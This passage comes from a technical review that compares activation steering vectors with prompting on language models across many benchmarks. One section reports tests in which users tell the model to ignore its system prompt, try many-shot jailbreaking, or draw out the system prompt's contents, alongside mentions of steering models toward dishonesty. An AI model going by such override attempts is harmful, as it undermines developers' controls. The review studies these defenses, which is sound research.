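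Some function vectors can be combined by adding and subtracting them. For example, one can start with the vector for "give the capital of the first country in a list", subtract the one for "copy the first item", and add the one for "copy the last item". The result should make the model give the capital of the last country. GPT-J did so 60% of the time with the combined vector, 32% of the time with ten examples in the prompt, and 15% of the time with a function vector computed directly from examples of the combined task. Combined vectors beat ten examples on three of eight tasks, but they could also do much worse. When the task was to translate the last word of a list into French, the combined vector scored 6% and the ten examples scored 45%.

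### Vectors for styles and instructions

Capitals and antonyms have short, definite answers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, instead tried to capture what examples do for open-ended writing, such as rewriting offensive comments politely. They run the model separately on each offensive sentence *xᵢ* and its polite version *yᵢ*, and join the last token's activations from all the layers into one long list, *h*. The in-context vector is the direction *v* of length 1 that maximises

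**average of [v · (h(yᵢ) − h(xᵢ))]²**

This is the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest. If all the pairs differ in much the same way, it is close to the difference-of-means direction. During a run, the method multiplies each layer's part of *v* by a steering strength and adds the result to the activation of every token at that layer. It then rescales each activation to its original length.

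A classifier judged 73.1% of Falcon-7B's rewritten comments to be toxic with five pairs of examples in the prompt, and 34.8% with an in-context vector made from five pairs. Vectors also made Llama-7B's writing formal more often than examples did (48.3% compared with 33.0%). However, the less toxic rewrites shared fewer words with the versions people had written. The examples were also a weak baseline, since they reduced the share of Falcon's rewrites judged toxic by only about seven percentage points. A vector's strength can be increased until the effect is large enough, but a prompt has no equivalent setting.

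Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared function vectors and in-context vectors on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*. Function vectors did better on all four tasks with precise answers: antonyms, synonyms, capitals of countries and capital letters. In-context vectors did better at making text less toxic and more positive, while the function vector for positive sentiment made the text less positive. Brumley and colleagues concluded that neither method could replace in-context learning in general.

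They also found a likely reason for the difference. The 20 most influential heads had a large total effect on the capitals task and a small one on detoxification, and across tasks this total closely tracked how well function vectors worked. When no small group of heads carries a behaviour, a sum of a few heads' outputs captures little of it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to function vectors, because Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but not of the function vectors.

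A prompt can also state what to do without giving any examples. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed instruction vectors from pairs of requests, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without an instruction to use JSON, a structured data format. The difference-of-means vector at the last token, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *u*. For format instructions, they chose the strength separately for each activation *h*:

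**α = z̄ − h · u**

Here *z̄* is the average of *h* · *u* on prompts that contain the instruction. Since *u* has length 1, adding *αu* sets *h* · *u* to exactly *z̄*. If *h* · *u* is already close to the average for JSON requests, the activation therefore changes only slightly.

Without steering or a written instruction, four models happened to meet the format requirements about 10% of the time. Instruction vectors raised this to about 30%, but written instructions alone raised it to between 60% and 90%, so the vectors reproduced less than half of the effect. Some of the shortfall comes from averaging. One instruction asks the model to finish with a particular sentence, which changes from prompt to prompt, and a vector averaged over many such prompts cannot preserve the sentence.

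Some instruction vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. A vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, apparently because the activations mostly represented which word the instruction mentioned. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. Length was easier to control. As they increased the strength of a brevity vector from 0 to 40, the model Phi-3's outline for a film shrank from 324 words to 23.

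### How often the methods work on other models

The early studies of task and function vectors used only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in each direction. For each combination of a model and a task, they compared accuracy using the vector with accuracy using five examples. This table gives the share of combinations that reached various fractions of the five-example accuracy:

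| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings used a strength of 1 and at most 16 heads, or 64 in the largest models. The search covered strengths from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 heads. In every case Da Silva and colleagues tried all the layers and reported the best score, so the table gives a generous estimate of the score someone would get by choosing the settings in advance.

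These results differ less from the original ones than they seem to. An average of 80–90% can include many weaker tasks, and in Hendel and colleagues' results for LLaMA 13B, only 10 of 18 tasks reached 90% of the accuracy with examples. The more serious problem is that in nearly a third of the combinations, task vectors did not reach even half of the five-example accuracy. Model size seems to help, since task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

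The test also casts doubt on whether a few heads carry the task. On Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals was ineffective until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English generally needed 64 or 128 heads. Other tasks, including translation into English, worked best with fewer. Some models may therefore concentrate some tasks in a few heads, as GPT-J seems to, but this is not true of in-context learning in general.

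A poor ranking of heads could also make a task look spread across more heads than it is. Todd and colleagues' method tests heads one at a time, so it may underrate heads that are only useful together. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their outputs on a task depart from what a simplified, averaged model of attention predicts. On a language task, only two of the ten heads it selected were also among the original method's ten. The sum of the new heads' average outputs gave a vector that scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the original heads. Better selection helps, but it seems unlikely to bring a task that uses 512 heads down to ten.

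### Whether a task vector acts like a single example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single worked example, which the model makes by blending all the examples in the original prompt. This could explain why one vector is sometimes not enough, however well chosen.

Their argument starts from a simplified transformer that has to work out an unknown matrix *W* from examples of the form *y* = *Wx*. With one layer of attention, the best such a model can do is to estimate the matrix, up to a constant factor, as

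**W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + …**

Each term is a matrix made from one example. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th entry of *y* times the *j*th entry of *x*. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single line. The sum of terms from several examples can have a higher rank, which a single example cannot produce even if it is a blend of many.

In the smallest case, the output should equal the input, so the correct *W* is the 2×2 identity matrix. If the only example is (1, 0) → (1, 0), the estimate *W′* has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). It correctly sends (1, 0) to (1, 0), but it sends the perpendicular input (0, 1) to (0, 0). A second example, (0, 1) → (0, 1), adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum is the identity. Combining the two examples into one, (1, 1) → (1, 1), does not work, because both rows of *W′* are then (1, 1), so the inputs (1, 0) and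 (0, 1) both produce (1, 1).

This suggests that task vectors should fail on tasks that run in two directions at once. For example, in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to make lowercase letters uppercase and uppercase letters lowercase. Dong and colleagues proved that a rank-one matrix cannot send *x* to *y* and also send *y* back to *x*, unless *y* equals *x* or −*x*. They then tested Llama-7B on tasks in one direction and in both, using ten examples:

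| Task | One way, examples | One way, task vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

On the letter task, the model could find the right letter with the task vector but chose its case at close to chance. This would be expected if the vector carried as much information as a single example, because "a → A" fits both making letters uppercase and swapping their case.

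The conjecture is more convincing as an estimate of how much a task vector can specify than as a description of a matrix inside the model. Llama-7B copied letters correctly 98% of the time with a task vector, which Dong and colleagues count as a success for their account because copying is the exception where *y* equals *x*. But their proof is about one pair of vectors, and as the 2×2 case shows, a rank-one matrix cannot copy every input. It also could not turn 26 unrelated letter vectors into their uppercase versions, yet the model capitalised letters correctly 91% of the time with a task vector. A trained model can already copy and capitalise, so the vector may only have to indicate which of the two to do.

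This estimate may be a little low. On Llama-13B, a task vector with no examples in the prompt averaged 72.3% accuracy over five groups of tasks, about the same as the 72.9% with two real examples. A blend of many examples can apparently improve accuracy more than one typical example does.

### Newer designs

The obvious remedy is to use more than one vector. Dong and colleagues kept a few examples in the prompt and put a separate task vector at every arrow. With four examples, Llama-13B averaged 81.5% without a task vector, 84.7% with one at the last arrow, and 85.6% with one at every arrow. On the two-way tasks, the scores were 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5%. These gains are modest, given that the method no longer removes the examples from the prompt.

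Other researchers let the vector depend on the input. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, judge a task vector by how closely the model's answer probabilities match those it gives with examples, and they designed the "linear task vector" to improve the match. They run the model on 256 unlabelled inputs, with and without examples in the prompt, and record the activation at the last token after the final layer. They then fit a matrix *M* that predicts the change caused by the examples from the activation without them. For a new input, the model uses

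**h′ = h + Mh**

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on eight text classification datasets, using 30 examples. The average accuracies on two of their five models were:

| Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples and no vector | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Original task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Linear task vector | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 83.0% | 82.7% |

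The linear task vector recovered about 85% of the benefit of the examples on Llama-2-13B and 62% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 43% and 38% for the original task vector. But the new method stores far more information, since *M* has nearly 17 million entries while an activation has 4,096, and the method produces a different vector for every input. The results show that a linear rule can predict much of what examples do to an activation, but they don't support the original claim that a single vector is enough.

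On Llama-3.1-8B, each input took 0.023 seconds with the method, compared with 0.224 seconds when the examples were in the prompt. Computing *M* took 43 seconds, so the method saves time overall after a little over 200 inputs. Kwon and colleagues also transferred the effect from one model to another. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 73.6% accuracy with its own linear task vectors and 80.0% with vectors from the 72-billion-parameter version. On one dataset, the larger model's vectors lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%, but the larger model had also done worse than the smaller one on that dataset with examples in the prompt.

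Most of these tests need only a label or a few words as an answer. Fixed vectors fail on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, according to Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*. Their own method starts from an exact formula for what examples do to an attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to, with weights that add up to 1. If *w* is the total weight on tokens outside the examples, then

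**u = wu′ + b**

Here *u* is the head's output with the examples in the prompt, *u′* is what the output would be if the head ignored them, and *b* is the weighted information from the examples. A head that puts 40% of its weight on the examples has a *w* of 0.6. The examples therefore shrink *u′* by 40% and add *b*, but function vectors can supply only the addition.

Xiong and colleagues build a task operator by recording *w* and *b* for every head and averaging them over a set of inputs. They then apply the averages when the model runs without examples. The averages are fixed, but the change to each head's output still depends on the input because *w* multiplies that output. This works only if *w* and *b* are similar across inputs for the same task, and Xiong and colleagues found that they were. They can also average operators from separate batches of examples, which lets them use more examples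 than would fit in one prompt.

Tests of task operators covered four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and eight tasks ranging from translation to school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Task operators did better overall than task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors, except mainly in cases where examples barely helped or did harm. They considerably narrowed the performance gap between prompts with and without examples, but did not close it. The most important layers and token positions were few and differed between tasks, which may be why methods that always intervene in the same place work for only some tasks.

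## Steering and prompting compared on the same tasks

Researchers usually compare a task vector with the few examples it replaces. A more useful comparison is with the best available prompt, because anyone who wants to change a model's output can also improve the prompt. Both methods should have access to the same data, so if a researcher trains a vector on 256 labelled questions, the prompt should be able to include them too. Both also need a similar amount of tuning, because searching over dozens of layers and strengths gives steering an unfair advantage over a one-sentence prompt that nobody has tried to improve. The final test should use questions that weren't used for tuning. It should also measure other abilities, since a method can do well on its target task while making the model worse at everything else. Few studies meet all these conditions, and in those that come closest, prompting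 mostly does better.

### Gemini 1.5

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported trying to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful by steering. The main test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with one correct answer per question. The team trained vectors on 256 of the questions by bi-directional preference optimization and kept the rest for validation and testing. For the prompting baseline, it put the same 256 questions in the prompt as worked examples. It also tried LoRA, a kind of finetuning that uses less compute because it trains only small additions to a model's weight matrices.

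On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and LoRA raised it by 17.8. The 256 examples raised it by about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. Even a vector trained for one step on one question added more than 10 points. A group at Google that tried the method for its own purposes strongly preferred the steered models to models with a system prompt.

These advantages disappeared when Google updated the model. On the second version, the unsteered score was 75%, the vector reached 92.6%, and both LoRA and the 256 examples reached about 95%. The internal group now strongly preferred the system prompt. The vector still added 17.6 points, as much as before, but prompting now did better. The team thinks the first version learned poorly from examples in its prompt, which made the baseline easy to beat.

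The team also found faults in its datasets. The vector had seemed to help on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers, raising one score from 25% to 56%, but a labelling error had swapped the right and wrong answers to every question. After reading through the data, the team concluded that HaluEval and TruthfulQA were both poor multiple-choice tests, and that the vector might only have taught the model to look for simple patterns in TruthfulQA's answers. When the second version answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, steering made the answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating them without knowing which were steered. The 95% from prompting may have the same problem, because 256 examples can also teach a model the patterns in a test.

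### AxBench

The Gemini experiments mainly tested one behaviour. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, tests 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and a typical one is the Golden Gate Bridge. The model must answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer, however irrelevant the concept is.

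For each concept, the methods that need training data get 144 examples, half of which contain the concept. The prompting baseline gets only the concept's description, from which another language model writes a prompt. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), relevance to the request (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

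**score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)**

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer that repeatedly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but doesn't address the request therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten requests per concept at 14 steering strengths, used five of the requests to choose the best strength, and reported the score on the other five.

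AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. The measure is the probability that the method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the four settings:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | 0.676 | – |
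| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting had the highest average steering score, and only LoReFT beat it in any of the four settings, by 0.701 to 0.698. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations that depends on the input, and Wu and colleagues class it as finetuning. Prompting's lead over the vectors was wider on the larger model, because its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B while the vectors improved little or got worse.

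A linear probe, a classifier that reads one direction in the activations, was nearly the best method in the detection column but one of the worst at making the model produce the same concepts. A direction that separates two kinds of text can be a poor steering vector because later layers may not act on it.

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to do both jobs with one direction *w*. For each token *i* in a training text, the method computes a detection score, *aᵢ* = max(0, *hᵢ* · *w*). It then steers with the average of the *k* highest scores, *ā*:

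**h′ = h + āw**

Training adjusts *w* to make the target response more probable and keep the remaining detection scores close to zero. The method then uses *w* as an ordinary steering vector, at whichever strength scored best on the five tuning requests. It scored slightly below prompting at one layer of Gemma-2-2B (0.633 compared with 0.698), but far below prompting on Gemma-2-9B.

AxBench tunes steering carefully and gives it more data than prompting, so poor tuning or too little data is unlikely to explain its result. But the trained steering vector did so badly that its training was evidently at fault, and later work confirmed this. The judge is also only roughly reliable, since its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with people's, about the same as people's scores had with one another (0.57). That is good enough to rank methods over hundreds of concepts, but small differences between methods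 mean little.

### Better-trained vectors

AxBench trained its vectors at a fixed strength of 1, then used them at other strengths. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead picked a random strength at each training step. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, this change helped raise the score of an ordinary trained vector from 0.072 to 0.663, above ReFT-r1's score.

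They also proposed a new training objective called Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS. Bi-directional preference optimization rewards a vector for changing a response's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues thought that this keeps the steered model too close to the original, which would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. RePS drops the comparison. If *r*⁺ is a response with the concept and *r*⁻ is one without it, and they have *n*₊ and *n*₋ tokens, the part of the objective that teaches steering is

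**Δ₊ = (β/n₊) log P(r⁺ | αv) − (1/n₋) log P(r⁻ | αv)**

Training increases Δ₊, which makes *r*⁺ more probable under steering and *r*⁻ less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long responses from counting more. The weight *β* is at least 1 and grows to emphasize *r*⁺ when the unsteered model gives it a much lower probability than *r*⁻.

The other part of the objective teaches suppression. It removes whatever the activation contains in the direction of *v*,

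**h′ = h − max(0, h · v) v / |v|²**

and rewards the model for preferring *r*⁻. For example, if *v* is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), while (−3, 1) stays the same because it already points away from the concept.

This table gives AxBench scores for single vectors and for prompting. The Gemma 3 models were tested on a different set of concepts and wrote longer answers, so their scores are not comparable with the Gemma 2 scores.

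| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-directional preference optimization | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Training on the target text | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS reached about 83% of the prompting score on the three larger models and beat prompting on the smallest. At the later layers tested, it did worse than prompting on both Gemma 2 models, scoring 0.624 against prompting's 1.072 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The choice of objective mattered less on the Gemma 3 models, where training on the target text did almost as well as RePS.

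Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, closed more of the gap with prompting by steering fewer tokens. Their method trains the vector's strength together with its direction, and adds the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model then writes its answer without further intervention, although attention heads can still carry information from the four steered tokens. The method scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 to 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 to 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 to 1.075). Heyman and Vandeputte also outperformed prompting on some models and tests, using vectors trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations.

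### Suppressing a concept

Subtracting a vector should make a model avoid the concept it represents. To test this, Wu and colleagues rewrote requests to invite the concept and reversed the concept score so that 2 meant the concept was absent. A system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept still did best, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B compared with 1.031 for the RePS vector. The gap was wider on some of the smaller models.

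The vectors had an advantage when users tried to override the instruction. In this test, Wu and colleagues used 20 concepts that a program could check for, and had the user tell the model to ignore its system prompt:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the request | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| RePS vector, better of the layers tested | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

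The system prompt worked less well on larger models, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to disregard earlier ones. A user's instructions cannot remove the vector, because the program running the model adds it regardless of the prompt. The table somewhat favors steering because it uses the result from the better layer for each Gemma 2 model. At the other layer, the vector did slightly worse than the system prompt on Gemma-2-9B and clearly worse on Gemma-2-2B.

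Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking on Gemma-3-12B, in which the user's message contains a long series of exchanges that break the rule. The vector resisted this much better than a system prompt at the start of the conversation, and about as well as one placed after the user's message. But placing the system prompt there sometimes led the model to reveal its contents. Bao and colleagues also found that prompting was easier to override than any of their vectors when requests asked the model to leave out a concept that the method was supposed to add.

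### Side effects

AxBench checks that an answer is fluent and on topic, but not whether it is correct. Bao and colleagues also tested steered models on a small version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while each method was adding one of 50 concepts:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, maths accuracy | Gemma-2-9B, steering score | Qwen2.5-32B, maths accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B, steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
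| No steering | 93.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 66.8% | 0.58 | 79.2% | 1.08 |
| Vector at every token | 4.2% | 0.75 | 6.9% | 0.90 |

The steering scores here are for the answers to the mathematics problems. Adding a vector at every token left the models almost unable to solve them. Steering only four tokens avoided most of this damage, but prompting was better on both measures. Steering's small lead over prompting with Qwen on AxBench therefore makes the vector look more useful than it would be.

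Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made the broadest comparison so far, in October 2026. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including prompting and finetuning, and measured both how strongly each method expressed a concept and what else it changed. Eleven measures of side effects covered fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and needless refusals. For each measure, they divided the deterioration by the range of possible scores, and then took the average:

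**side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range**

They reversed the sign for measures on which a lower score is better. A side effect of 0.10 means the model got worse by an average of 10% of each measure's range.

On both models, any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. The strongest method was the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's technique that steers every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects, and trained methods balanced the two better than averaged vectors did.

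This conclusion could depend on giving the eleven measures equal weight, since a user might care about mathematics but not about needless refusals. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method at any strength had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than prompting. When they concentrated the weights on just a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

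Another test shows how the methods differ in practice. Yang and colleagues trained on English text and then gave Gemma-2-2B requests in English and in four other languages: Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Here "concept" is the rise in the concept score, and "relevance" is the fall in the score for answering the request, both out of 2:

| Method | Concept, English | Relevance, English | Concept, other languages | Relevance, other languages |
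|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | +1.03 | −0.20 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | +1.31 | −0.48 | +1.34 | −0.58 |
| RePS | +0.92 | −0.48 | +0.89 | −0.82 |
| Difference-of-means vector | +0.31 | −0.27 | +0.31 | −0.61 |

RePS added the concept about as well as prompting did, but its answers lost more than four times as much relevance. In the other languages, the vectors kept almost all of their main effect but did more damage, so measuring only the concept would have missed the problem.

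The comparison may slightly understate how well single-layer vectors work in the smaller model. Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B. RePS had scored 0.756 on AxBench at layer 10 of that model, compared with 0.606 at layer 20. The choice of layer does not explain the result on Gemma-2-9B, where layer 20 is near the middle. The 23 methods also did not include the four-token vectors of Bao and colleagues, which were designed to do less damage, but prompting kept its advantage over those vectors in Bao and colleagues' own mathematics test.

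### Results that favour steering

Some comparisons find that steering reduces unwanted behaviour with less harm than prompting. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) tested this on social bias in Mistral 7B Instruct, a 2023 model. They computed eight vectors, for age, race, religion and other categories, each from 300 contrast pairs taken from the BBQ dataset. A typical BBQ question describes police stopping a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and asks who was driving. Nothing in the question settles this, so the right answer is that one can't tell. The unsteered model chose David Li, and the steered model answered correctly.

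| Method | BBQ accuracy, average | Unbiased answers on CLEAR-Bias, average | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Prompting | 61.1% | 73.7% | 34.4% |
| Finetuning with LoRA | 58.4% | 70.7% | 27.3% |
| Steering vectors | 65.0% | 76.8% | 46.8% |

CLEAR-Bias uses jailbreak prompts and was not used to compute the vectors, so the gain there suggests that the vectors captured more than BBQ's format. The small loss of general knowledge is also impressive compared with the other methods. However, on BBQ's questions about religion, steering scored 58.0% and prompting scored 65.7%, although the paper's abstract reports improvements over prompting in all cases.

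The baseline was weak. The prompt was one fixed sentence asking for fair and unbiased answers without stereotypes, and it included none of the BBQ questions used to compute the vectors. Siddique and colleagues tuned the vectors' strength on separate validation questions but did not tune the prompt. Strangely, the sentence about fairness also lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by 16 points. This suggests that the old model handled added instructions badly, just as the first Gemini 1.5 handled examples badly. The experiment shows that vectors can reduce bias with little compute, but a good few-shot prompt on a current model might do as well or better.

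Clark (2026) reports a larger advantage with a more elaborate method, AntiPaSTO, which modifies a weight matrix rather than adding a vector. It breaks the matrix into input patterns and the output each one produces, then learns to rotate the input patterns and change how strongly each one counts. A setting of +1 should push the model one way and −1 the other, while 0 leaves it unchanged. The training data are 800 pairs of unfinished prompts, without labelled answers. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest.

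Clark tested AntiPaSTO on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. The score rises when answers flip in the intended direction, and falls when they flip the wrong way or when answers to unrelated questions change, such as the model's favourite colour. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, a prompt written by another language model scored 13.0, a simple instruction scored 4.5, and activation addition scored 0. The "6.9 times" improvement in the paper's abstract is over the simple instruction. The improvement over the model-written prompt is 2.4 times. AntiPaSTO also beat the model-written prompt on four of the five other values tested, all except courage.

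It was much less precise than the headline score suggests. It flipped 47% of answers to the control questions, which honesty should not affect, while the simple instruction flipped 13.4%. Results varied with the random starting point, and larger models needed more tuning. With extra tuning, the best runs scored 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B but only 9.4 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Steering may change a model's behavior even when the model resists the same request in a prompt. Clark told OLMo-3-7B-Think to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another, and both prompts moved its answers away from honesty by about the same amount, whereas AntiPaSTO's two settings moved them in opposite directions. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that internal methods are useful when researchers need to see how a model behaves in a state that it refuses to adopt when asked.

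### Memory, context and the choice between them

A steering vector takes up no room in the context, whereas a model has to store information about every token of a prompt, so a prompt's share of this memory equals its share of the context's tokens. *On representation steering* estimates that a 100-token steering prompt takes about 2.5% of the memory in a 4,096-token context, against about 0.02% for a vector. The prompt also adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. Saving space is therefore a poor reason to prefer steering over a short instruction.

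The saving matters more when a vector replaces many examples. A prompt with 256 worked questions can be many thousands of tokens long. Kwon and colleagues' linear task vectors were about ten times as fast as a prompt with 30 examples. Someone who has to classify millions of short texts might accept losing a few points of accuracy for that speed.

For most other purposes, a prompt is the better first choice. It can state exactly what the user wants, it does less damage to other abilities, and prompting tends to work better as models get better at following instructions. Several requests are also easier to combine in a prompt than as vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme, and applied up to four at once. Each preference showed less clearly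 as they added more vectors, with all four methods they used to combine them. Many vectors also worked less well for summaries and emails than for the short questions used to compute them. They did not test prompting on the same tasks, so the size of its advantage there is unknown.

Steering is more attractive than prompting when the person writing the prompt may be working against the developer, when a model refuses to adopt a behaviour that researchers want to study, or when they need to vary the behaviour's strength gradually. Anyone who uses steering should test the model's other abilities at the chosen strength. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that side effects among 67 behaviours are largely predictable in advance, which offers some help in deciding what to test. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so people who can only send text to a company's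 model and read the reply can't use it.

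## Why a vector and a prompt can have similar effects, and where they differ

A prompt or a steering vector can make a model flatter its user or answer in JSON, and in some tests the two work about equally well. Two recent accounts try to explain why. One treats both as ways of changing the probability that a model assigns to a concept. The other compares how they change each token's activation.

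### Examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model can answer in line with some concept *c*, such as a psychopathic persona, or not, which they write as *c′*. They call the probability that the model implicitly gives to *c*, after reading a context *x*, its belief in *c*. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how probable *c* was beforehand (the prior) and on how much better *c* explains the context than *c′* does (the evidence). When probabilities are written as odds, the prior and the evidence multiply, so their logarithms add:

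**log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]**

The left side is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the probability of *c* is 50% and positive when it is higher. The function σ from the section on training vectors turns log-odds back into a probability.

Examples in the prompt change the evidence term. If every example fits the persona and each counts equally against *c′*, the log-odds should rise in a straight line with the number of shots, *N*. Real models learn less from later examples than from early ones. In earlier experiments, the model's error on the *n*th example fell towards a floor roughly as *A*/*n*^α, where *A* and α are constants. (This α is an exponent and has nothing to do with steering strength, which is *m* in this account.) Bigelow and colleagues take the total evidence to be the sum of these shrinking amounts:

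**A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α)**

This step takes its shape from observed learning curves. A strict Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would not discount the later ones.

Steering changes the prior term, according to the account. Here the argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is contested. If the model represents *c* as a direction *d*, and other concepts have directions at right angles to it, then a linear readout of the activation *h* can give the log-odds as *d* · *h* plus a constant. Adding *m* times *d* to the activation gives

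**d · (h + md) = d · h + m|d|²**

The log-odds therefore rise by *am*, where *a* = |*d*|², whatever the activation was before. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as a change of prior because it doesn't depend on the input. Their last premise is that the probability of an answer that fits *c* equals the model's belief in *c*. If *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, the result is

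**log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)**

and the probability of the behaviour is σ of this number. (Some equations in the paper have a minus sign inside σ, which would make examples reduce the behaviour. The ordinary σ fits the reasoning and the results.)

The formula also predicts how many shots it takes for the behaviour to reach a probability of 50%. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

**N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))**

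In a made-up case with *a* = 2, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are 2*m* − 4 + √*N*. Without steering (*m* = 0), they reach zero at 16 shots. Steering at strength 1 lowers this to 4 shots, and steering at strength −1 raises it to 36.

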